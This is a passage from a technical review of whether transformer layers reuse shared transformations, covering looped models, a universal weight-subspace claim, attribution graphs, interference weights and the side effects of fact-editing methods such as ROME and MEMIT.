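All layers use the same $U$, $V$ and bank of small matrices $C_k$, and each block has its own mixing weights $p_{ik}$. The compressed model has a seventh as many parameters in its transformer layers as BERT, and it performed about as well on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. It comes close to reusing a small set of transformations, but it learned them by training to imitate BERT's predictions, because approximating BERT's weights was not enough by itself.

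As evidence that BERT's weights are redundant, Ren and colleagues report that half of the dimensions capture more than 90% of the variance of each block, and nearly 80% for two blocks placed side by side. The Marchenko–Pastur law predicts almost the same figures for Gaussian random matrices: 89% for a square matrix and 79% for two unrelated ones side by side. The reported figures are therefore not evidence of structure shared between layers.

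### Looped language models

A looped model runs the same group of layers, including attention, several times. *Loop Dropout* (2026) traces the idea from Universal Transformers and ALBERT, which reused parameters across layers, to Huginn and Ouro, which brought it to pretrained language models.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the cost of this sharing. All their models perform 20 layer steps per token. The first two and last two layers run once, and the middle 16 steps use either 16 separate layers or a block of 8, 4 or 2 layers repeated 2, 4 or 8 times. They fitted one formula for the loss to 116 training runs:

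$$L=E+A\,\big(N_{\text{once}}+r^{\varphi}N_{\text{rec}}\big)^{-\alpha}+B\,D^{-\beta}.$$

Here $N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters that run once, $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number in the repeated block, $r$ is the number of repeats, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The remaining letters are fitted constants. If $\varphi=1$, a block run four times counts as four separate blocks, and if $\varphi=0$, the repeats add nothing. The fit gave $\varphi=0.46$, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53, so a block run four times counts as $4^{0.46}\approx1.9$ separate blocks.

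Looped models beat ordinary ones at equal parameter count but trail them at equal training compute. A 410-million-parameter model with four loops matches an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but training it takes as much compute as training an ordinary model with a billion. At equal compute, the four-loop models had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 nats higher, which means they gave the true next token 5% to 8% less probability. The gap was 0.061 nats in a later run with about 20 times the compute.

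*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) compared looped models with ordinary transformers at equal parameter counts and with equal data, but allowed the looped models more compute. The 1.3-billion-parameter looped models, which repeat the middle third of their layers, scored up to 2.99 points higher than the ordinary transformers on CORE, a collection of language benchmarks.

If ordinary layers at different depths already applied the same transformations, replacing them with a loop should barely reduce performance, and $\varphi$ should be near 1. A value of 0.46 suggests that separate layers learn things that one repeated block can't. But $\varphi$ also depends on how well the loop trains. Adding parallel residual streams between loops raised it to 0.65, and sending gradients through only the last half of the loops lowered it to 0.38. So 0.46 is better read as the result of one training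 recipe than as a limit on how much layers could share.

Looping might hurt reasoning less than factual recall, because stored facts leave little to reuse. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons at equal compute in which looped models trailed on factual knowledge but closed the gap on reasoning. Their own results don't clearly support this. The exponent for knowledge questions was between 0.46 and 1, and reasoning tasks showed no consistent difference between architectures.

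Developers can also convert an existing model. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) describes turning OLMo 2 1B into a looped model, with separate layers at each end and a shared core. The conversion needed further training with varying numbers of loops, so the sharing comes from that training and is little evidence about the original weights. *Scaling Looped MoE Language Models under Matched Budgets* (2026) describes using the parameters saved by looping to add experts to each layer, much as the translation model used its savings to widen a layer.

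### The universal subspace claim

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that networks with the same architecture converge, layer by layer, on a common low-dimensional subspace of weights, largely regardless of their starting values and training data. Their method stacks the matching weights of many models, subtracts an average, keeps the leading principal directions, and rebuilds each model from them.

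The method was applied to 500 vision transformers (image classifiers), 50 versions of Llama 3 8B, 177 versions of GPT-2 and 500 adapters (small low-rank updates added to a fixed model) for Mistral 7B. The vision transformers averaged 94.1% accuracy when rebuilt from 16 directions, compared with 94.4% for the originals. Accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8% for five models that were not used to compute the directions.

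Critics object that most of these models are related. All 500 adapters modify one Mistral model, and the Llama, GPT-2 and Flan-T5 collections each consist of fine-tuned versions of a common parent. The vision transformers came unfiltered from a public site, so many may share a parent too. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. If a parent's weight vector has length 100 and each fine-tuned copy moves by 1 in its own perpendicular direction, the parent accounts for 99.99% of each copy's squared length.

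The method can pick up this inheritance in two ways, depending on which average it subtracts. If it averages over both rows and models, most of the parent's matrix stays in the data and supplies the leading directions. If it averages over models only, the subtraction removes most of the parent's matrix, but the rebuilding step adds the average back. The rebuilt models also keep their own first and last layers. An informative baseline would keep those layers too and fill in the layers between them with the average of all the models, using no principal directions.

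The adapters are a better test because they exclude the parent's weights. When unseen adapters were rebuilt using directions computed from 450 others, they scored 72.3 on a measure of text overlap, close to the original adapters' 73.7. Directions from only 50 adapters gave 55.8. This suggests that fine-tuning one model on many tasks changes it in related ways, but it doesn't show that separately trained models would share directions.

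Kaushik and colleagues also tested nine ResNet-50 image classifiers, each trained from scratch on different data. They rebuilt each classifier from directions computed on the other eight, keeping 80% of the variance, and average accuracy on five datasets fell from 81.0% to 77.9%. But the directions describe single filters, the small grids of weights that slide over an image. A 3 by 3 filter has nine weights, so its subspace has at most nine dimensions. About two-thirds of ResNet-50's convolutional layers use 1 by 1 filters, which have one weight each, so rebuilding them changes nothing.

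A feed-forward layer has no such small grid, and its neurons have no natural order, so detecting a common subspace across transformers trained from scratch would require aligning their neurons first. Finding one would show only that different models resemble one another, whereas reuse means that one model applies the same transformation to different inputs.

### "Could be shared" and "is shared"

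Although feed-forward layers can be compressed, deleting them without adding other layers makes a model much worse. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) compared standard transformers with models that have no feed-forward layers, at 6 to 87 million parameters. At equal depth, the attention-only models were worse by 0.47 nats, or about 37% less probability for the true next token. Using the freed parameters for more attention layers shrank the gap to 0.006 nats.

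The weights suggest that when feed-forward layers are removed, other weights take over their work. In standard models, the matrices that carry content gain rank throughout training, and without feed-forward layers this growth moved to attention's output matrix. So a successful replacement does not reveal what the original layers did, and this result does not imply that feed-forward layers do almost nothing. Similarly, if a model trains well with one shared layer, the task allows sharing, but a model with twelve separate layers might not learn the same function in each.

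Researchers could address that question directly in one trained model, without retraining. They would replace the feed-forward layer at one depth with the layer from another, rescale its output to the usual size, and compare the loss with the loss after deleting the layer or inserting a random one. Swapping whole layers doesn't require aligning neurons. Even if the borrowed layer did no better than the random one, the two layers could still share some transformations. The overlap score from the section on rank can test for this by comparing the two layers' local maps at the same input, after subtracting each layer's average map.

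## What reuse would change for explaining and editing a model

If a feed-forward layer reuses its transformations, a researcher could describe the layer more briefly and change many behaviours with one edit. Both benefits would depend on the rank of the transformations and how often the model uses them.

### How much shorter a description gets

Suppose a layer handles $m$ input features, such as countries, and applies $n$ operations to them, such as finding the capital or the currency. A table of every feature-operation pair needs $m\times n$ entries. If the layer reuses its operations, a description needs only $m$ features and $n$ transformations. For 1,000 features and 20 operations, the description has 1,020 items instead of 20,000.

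This comparison is too generous to the shared description, because a table entry takes only two vectors and a gated transformation of rank $r$ takes $2r+1$. In total, the table takes $2mn$ vectors and the shared description takes $m+n(2r+1)$. At rank 32 these totals are 40,000 and 2,300, so the shared description is about 17 times shorter.

However, a rank-32 map has only 32 independent output directions, so it cannot map 1,000 features to 1,000 unrelated outputs. That would take a rank of about 1,000, and 20 such maps would need 41,020 vectors, slightly more than the table. A linear map can store roughly one arbitrary input-output pair per unit of rank. A single high-rank "capital of" transformation could therefore be storing individual pairs, as a table does, so the number of transformations means little without their ranks.

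Reuse might also explain why sparse autoencoders (SAEs) miss some concepts. Lindsey and colleagues note that the part of an activation an SAE fails to reconstruct can be rewritten as a sum of terms, each a transform applied to a feature from the previous layer. If a feature is active at one position in 10,000 and a transform at one in 100, and the two are independent, they occur together once in a million positions. An SAE might never learn a feature for such a rare combination, although both of its parts are fairly common. Lindsey and colleagues have not yet tested this idea.

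### Transforms in attribution graphs

In the attribution graphs that Anthropic researchers published in Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, the nodes are active features, the prompt's tokens, reconstruction errors and candidate next tokens. The edges are linear effects, so a feature's activity is the sum of its incoming edges.

A transcoder feature can be a node because it always writes the same vector. A MOLT transform has no fixed output, since what it writes depends on what it reads. Lindsey and colleagues therefore attach transforms to the edges, and label each edge with the transforms that carried it. Suppose a source feature has activity $h$ and writing vector $d$, and a target feature has reading vector $e$. With the gates held fixed, the MOLT formula makes the source's contribution to the target

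$$h\sum_t \phi(g_t)\;e^\top U_tV_t\,d .$$

Each term is the share of the edge that one transform carries.

These labels make it easy to check for reuse. If the same transform carries the edges from "France" to "Paris" and from "Poland" to "Warsaw", the substitute layer applies one operation to both countries. Lindsey and colleagues report some transforms that perform interpretable computations, but their evidence is qualitative. Many edges ran through transforms that select for key words such as "is" or "Assistant", and the role of these transforms was unclear. Other transforms, like the "France" one mentioned earlier, seemed redundant. They also found the graphs more unwieldy than those built from transcoders alone.

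### Graphs of weight subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues built attribution graphs whose nodes are VPD subcomponents at particular token positions. The edge from subcomponent $c'$ to subcomponent $c$ is

$$\mathrm{attr}(c'\to c)=\Big(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\Big)^{*}a_{c'}\,g_{c'},$$

where $a$ is the amount a subcomponent reads from its input and $g$ is its causal importance. The star means that the derivative ignores paths through other subcomponents, so the edge measures only a direct effect.

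For the prompt "The princess lost", the four-layer model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents that this one prediction needs, while an adversary partly or wholly removed the others. They ended up with 150. The two strongest paths to "her" do different work:

- Subcomponents in the first feed-forward layer respond to "princess", and attention in the fourth layer carries the information that she is female to the next position. The attention subcomponents that choose where to look are active almost everywhere and simply attend to the previous token.
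- Subcomponents in the third feed-forward layer respond to "lost" as a verb and make object pronouns more likely.

Searching without the adversary left only six subcomponents, nearly all of them on these two paths. With only those six active, the probability of "her" was 0.895, higher than in the full model. When an adversary could choose which of the other subcomponents to keep, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the graph of 150. The small graph is enough to produce the answer on its own, but it leaves out subcomponents that suppress rival answers. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier work that finds circuits by masking.

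For "The prince lost", the search returned 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the princess graph at the same positions. This is some evidence of sharing, but the prompts share two of their three words, so even a layer that worked like a lookup table would reuse many parts. A sentence with a different verb and a different kind of person would be a stronger test.

Another case separates general from specific parts more clearly. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing two writing subcomponents, one from the third feed-forward layer and one from the fourth, cut this to 0.046. Some of the lost probability went to other closing symbols, such as a round bracket. This suggests that the model uses partly separate machinery to predict that a closing symbol comes next and to predict which one.

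Attribution graphs don't fully explain a model's output, because the graph alone isn't enough to compute it. An edge gives the strength of an influence on one prompt but not the function that connects the two nodes. The derivative can also understate an influence, for example when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token.

### Interference weights

Researchers could instead try to read the connections between features directly from the weights, without using prompts. To find how strongly one feature drives another, they would take the dot product of the first feature's writing vector and the second's reading vector. This product, called a virtual weight, is the same for every input.

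Superposition makes virtual weights unreliable. For example, the three feature vectors in the earlier discussion of the SVD are 120 degrees apart and have dot products of −0.5 with one another. Each feature therefore seems to suppress the other two, even if the three never occur in the same text. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections interference weights, which they define as links between interpretable parts that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

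Researchers at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 256 dimensions and a transcoder in place of its feed-forward layer. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

Turner and colleagues measured each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average rise in prediction loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Its effectiveness estimates how much the predictions change:

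$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $a$ lists what the weight adds to the score of every possible next token and the variance uses the model's predicted probabilities $p$. If a weight adds 2 to the score of a token with probability 0.0001, its effectiveness at that position is 0.0002. A weight that adds only 1 to a token with probability 0.3 scores 0.105, about 500 times more. A weight can therefore be large and still do almost nothing, because its target is never a plausible answer when its source is active.

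Sorting the weights by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. A weight's size was a good guide to its effectiveness in some cases, such as a feature for Chinese text, and a poor one in others.

| Virtual weights kept, by effectiveness | Increase in loss (nats) |
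|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.070 |

The remaining 15% still amounts to about 50 million weights, because the original model's 2.9 million parameters expand into 331 million virtual weights. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, so removing interference does not leave a small circuit diagram. Turner and colleagues suspect that they described the model in the wrong units. If the model sorts tokens by language or part of speech and then applies simple rules to those groups, a table of token pairs would not show the rules. That would be reuse, but they did not test for it.

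Interference affects shared transformations too. A MOLT transform implies a number for every pair of input and output features, and most of those pairs may never matter. Lindsey and colleagues attribute their difficulty in reading transforms this way to interference. Turner and colleagues expect similar effects between the subcomponents of parameter decompositions. A researcher who sees one matrix link France to Paris and Poland to Warsaw still has to check on real text that the model uses both links.

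### How far an edit reaches

The average alive subcomponent in Goodfire's four-layer model matters at about 2.1% of positions. Suppose an editor wants to change what the model does at 10 positions in a million, perhaps to correct one fact. Rewriting an average subcomponent would affect about 20,600 of those million positions, or some 2,000 for each intended one. Rewriting a part that matters only at the 10 intended positions would affect no others, while rewriting one of the subcomponents that attend to the previous token would affect nearly every position.

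Reuse makes broad changes easier. If the model formats all dates with one transformation, one edit changes how it formats every date, so the editor doesn't have to find and change a separate entry for each pattern.

Editing neurons can do more damage than their effect on ordinary text suggests. The 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B probably matter at few positions in web text, but they include almost all the neurons that the model uses for months, weekdays and hours. Changing them to alter how the model counts months would probably break addition as well, and a test on ordinary text might barely detect it.

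### The emoticon edit

Bushnaq and colleagues tried one edit by hand, to make the small model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with "o" after ":" or "=". The model must not do this when a colon is ordinary punctuation, so changing its response to the token itself would not work.

In the writing matrix of the third feed-forward layer, they found six subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon and little else. They picked one and replaced its writing vector $u$:

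$$W'=W-\Big(u+\alpha\,\frac{e_o}{\lVert e_o\rVert}\Big)v^\top,$$

where $e_o$ is the output vector of the token "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The new writing vector is $-\alpha\,e_o/\lVert e_o\rVert$. It points away from "o" because this subcomponent's reading, $v\cdot x$, is negative when it matters. With $\alpha=3$ and a reading of −2, the layer adds 6 units in the direction of "o".

The edit made "o" much more likely after the start of an emoticon. To measure side effects, the researchers computed the KL divergence between the original and edited models on the 20 tokens on either side of each position where the subcomponent matters, and on a sample of all positions where it does not.

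They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank update to a weight matrix. They trained the LoRA update to predict "o" in the same positions and to leave the neighbouring tokens alone.

| Method | Side effects on nearby tokens | Side effects on other text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 10 training examples | Smaller than the manual edit's | Larger than the manual edit's |
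| LoRA, 947 training examples | Smaller | Smaller |

With enough examples, ordinary training with LoRA made a better edit than the manual one, which needed no training. But the researchers used the decomposition to choose LoRA's examples, by looking for positions where the subcomponent matters. The decomposition may be more useful for finding those positions than for editing the model by hand.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a behaviour that seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. It is a modest case of reuse, in which one part handles several opening characters and one change affects them all. However, the other five subcomponents have similar descriptions, so the model may divide the job among several parts, or the decomposition may have split one part into several.

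Low importance values also don't guarantee that an edit will have no side effects. VPD is trained so that weakening or removing an unimportant subcomponent does little harm, but that training doesn't test what happens if the subcomponent starts writing something else. Where the importance is zero, the reading $v\cdot x$ can still be large because superposed features overlap, and an edited writing vector would then add something new. This is a reason to measure side effects on text where the subcomponent supposedly doesn't matter, as Bushnaq and colleagues did.

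### Steering with experts

Steering changes what a model does as it runs, without altering its weights. Oldfield and colleagues steered with single experts from their Mixture of Decoders by adding an expert's output to the layer's output $y$:

$$\hat y=y+\lambda\,W_n^\top z .$$

Here $z$ is the vector of hidden neurons and $\lambda$ is the strength. The equivalent for a transcoder adds a fixed vector, $\hat y=y+\lambda\,d_n$. An expert's contribution depends on the input, so in principle it could apply an operation, not just push the text towards a topic.

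Oldfield and colleagues steered with each of the first 100 experts at $\lambda=100$, generating ten 32-token continuations of "Let's talk about" per expert. Two language models rated how far the ten texts shared a theme or pattern, and how fluent they were. The experts did about as well as transcoder features, with a similar trade-off between the two scores. Oldfield and colleagues present this as a check that the experts affect the output predictably, and do not claim to compete with the best steering methods.

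The test can't distinguish an expert that performs an operation from one that promotes a topic. An expert that always pushes the text towards football would score well on a shared theme, while one that turns whatever the text mentions into the past tense might score poorly. A single prompt also gives an operation no variety of input to act on. A better test would steer with the same expert on prompts about many subjects and check whether the output changes in the same way each time.

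### Rank-one fact editing

The best-known method for editing feed-forward weights treats them as a table. Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, in 2022. It takes the layer's pattern of neuron activations for a subject as a key $k_\star$, chooses a new output $v_\star$ that leads to the desired answer, and changes the writing matrix $W$ so that the key produces that output. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, give the update as

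$$\hat W=W+(v_\star-Wk_\star)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_\star)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_\star)^\top k_\star},$$

where $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text. Multiplying by $k_\star$ gives exactly $v_\star$. Any other key $k$ receives the same change in output, scaled by $k_\star^\top C^{-1}k\,/\,k_\star^\top C^{-1}k_\star$.

ROME tries to add an entry for a single key to a matrix that many inputs use, and the matrix $C$ shifts the change towards neurons that other text rarely uses. Suppose a layer has two unrelated neurons with average squared activities of 4 and 1, and the key is $(1,1)$. An input that activates only the first neuron, with strength 1, gets 20% of the change, and one that activates only the second gets 80%. Splitting the change evenly would raise the average squared side effect from 0.8 to 1.25 times the squared change for the edited key.

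Editing works less cleanly in practice. Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, to give Germany as Elon Musk's birthplace. The original answer, "South" (for South Africa), became the top token at layer 42, but after the edit "Germany" was the top token by layer 24, so the model did not process the new fact as it had the old one. Another edit, which placed China in Antarctica, raised the model's perplexity fiftyfold. The denominator in the formula and the size of the update were both about a thousand times outside their normal range.

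The choice of layer is also uncertain. ROME usually relies on causal tracing, which corrupts the model's input and finds the layer where restoring the original activations best recovers the answer. For three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, Benz and colleagues got layers 16, 12 and 20. They chose these individual cases to demonstrate a tool, but the cases fit wider results. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that edits in higher layers carry over poorly to rephrased prompts. The paper attributes this to the keys for two phrasings of the same fact drifting apart with depth, so that an entry written for one phrasing responds less to the other. Edits also failed on questions that combine the new fact with another one.

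Editing a model several times in a row can work much worse than editing it once. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), ROME's scores for keeping earlier edits and for leaving other facts unchanged both fell to zero within 25 edits on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. MEMIT, a 2023 successor that spreads each change over several layers, kept both scores at 1.0 on GPT-J. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that newer methods such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit have largely reduced the side effects.

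### What to measure before and after an edit

An edit can do harm even when perplexity stays low. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that MEMIT raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity only from 17.80 to 17.90, but shifted its predictions as measured by KL divergence. Pruning the edited model with a mask reversed the edits, which suggests that the original facts were still in the weights.

Before changing a part, an editor should measure:

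- How often the part matters, on ordinary text and separately on tasks that rarely occur there, such as arithmetic.
- How strongly the part reads from inputs where it supposedly doesn't matter.
- Whether other parts do the same job, by removing the part and checking whether the behaviour survives.

After the edit, the editor should go beyond the same prompts and test new phrasings, questions that depend on the changed behaviour, and inputs that use the edited part but whose outputs should not change. The editor should also report accuracy for each task, since the curvature edit harmed arithmetic but left logic mostly intact. A random change of the same size to the same matrix shows how much damage any edit would do, and a trained low-rank update shows what a method can achieve without any theory of the layer. If more edits will follow, the editor should repeat the tests after each one.

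### Benefits that depend on causal reuse

A short description of a layer can have some benefits even if the layer does not actually reuse one computation across inputs. Suppose a model stores 50 capitals as 50 separate entries, and a researcher fits them all with one rank-50 map. The map can predict the model's answers for those 50 countries and may be easier to store or search than the entries, but it would not correctly describe how the layer works.

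The difference appears when someone relies on the map for more than the cases it was fitted to. For a fifty-first country, the map would give an answer unrelated to the model's own. Changing the map to return currencies instead of capitals would change the substitute's output for all 50 countries at once, but an editor would have to rewrite 50 entries in the original weights to get the same effect. Forecasts of side effects based on the map would also be wrong, because damaging the model's entry for France would leave its entry for Poland intact.

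If the layer computes all the capitals with one low-rank transformation, an edit chosen using 25 countries should work on the other 25, and in the original weights as well as the substitute. The transfer score from the earlier section can be used to test the edit, with the edit as the candidate transformation and random edits of equal size as the baseline. The emoticon experiment could have included such a test by choosing the edit on colons alone and measuring its effect on "=" and ";".
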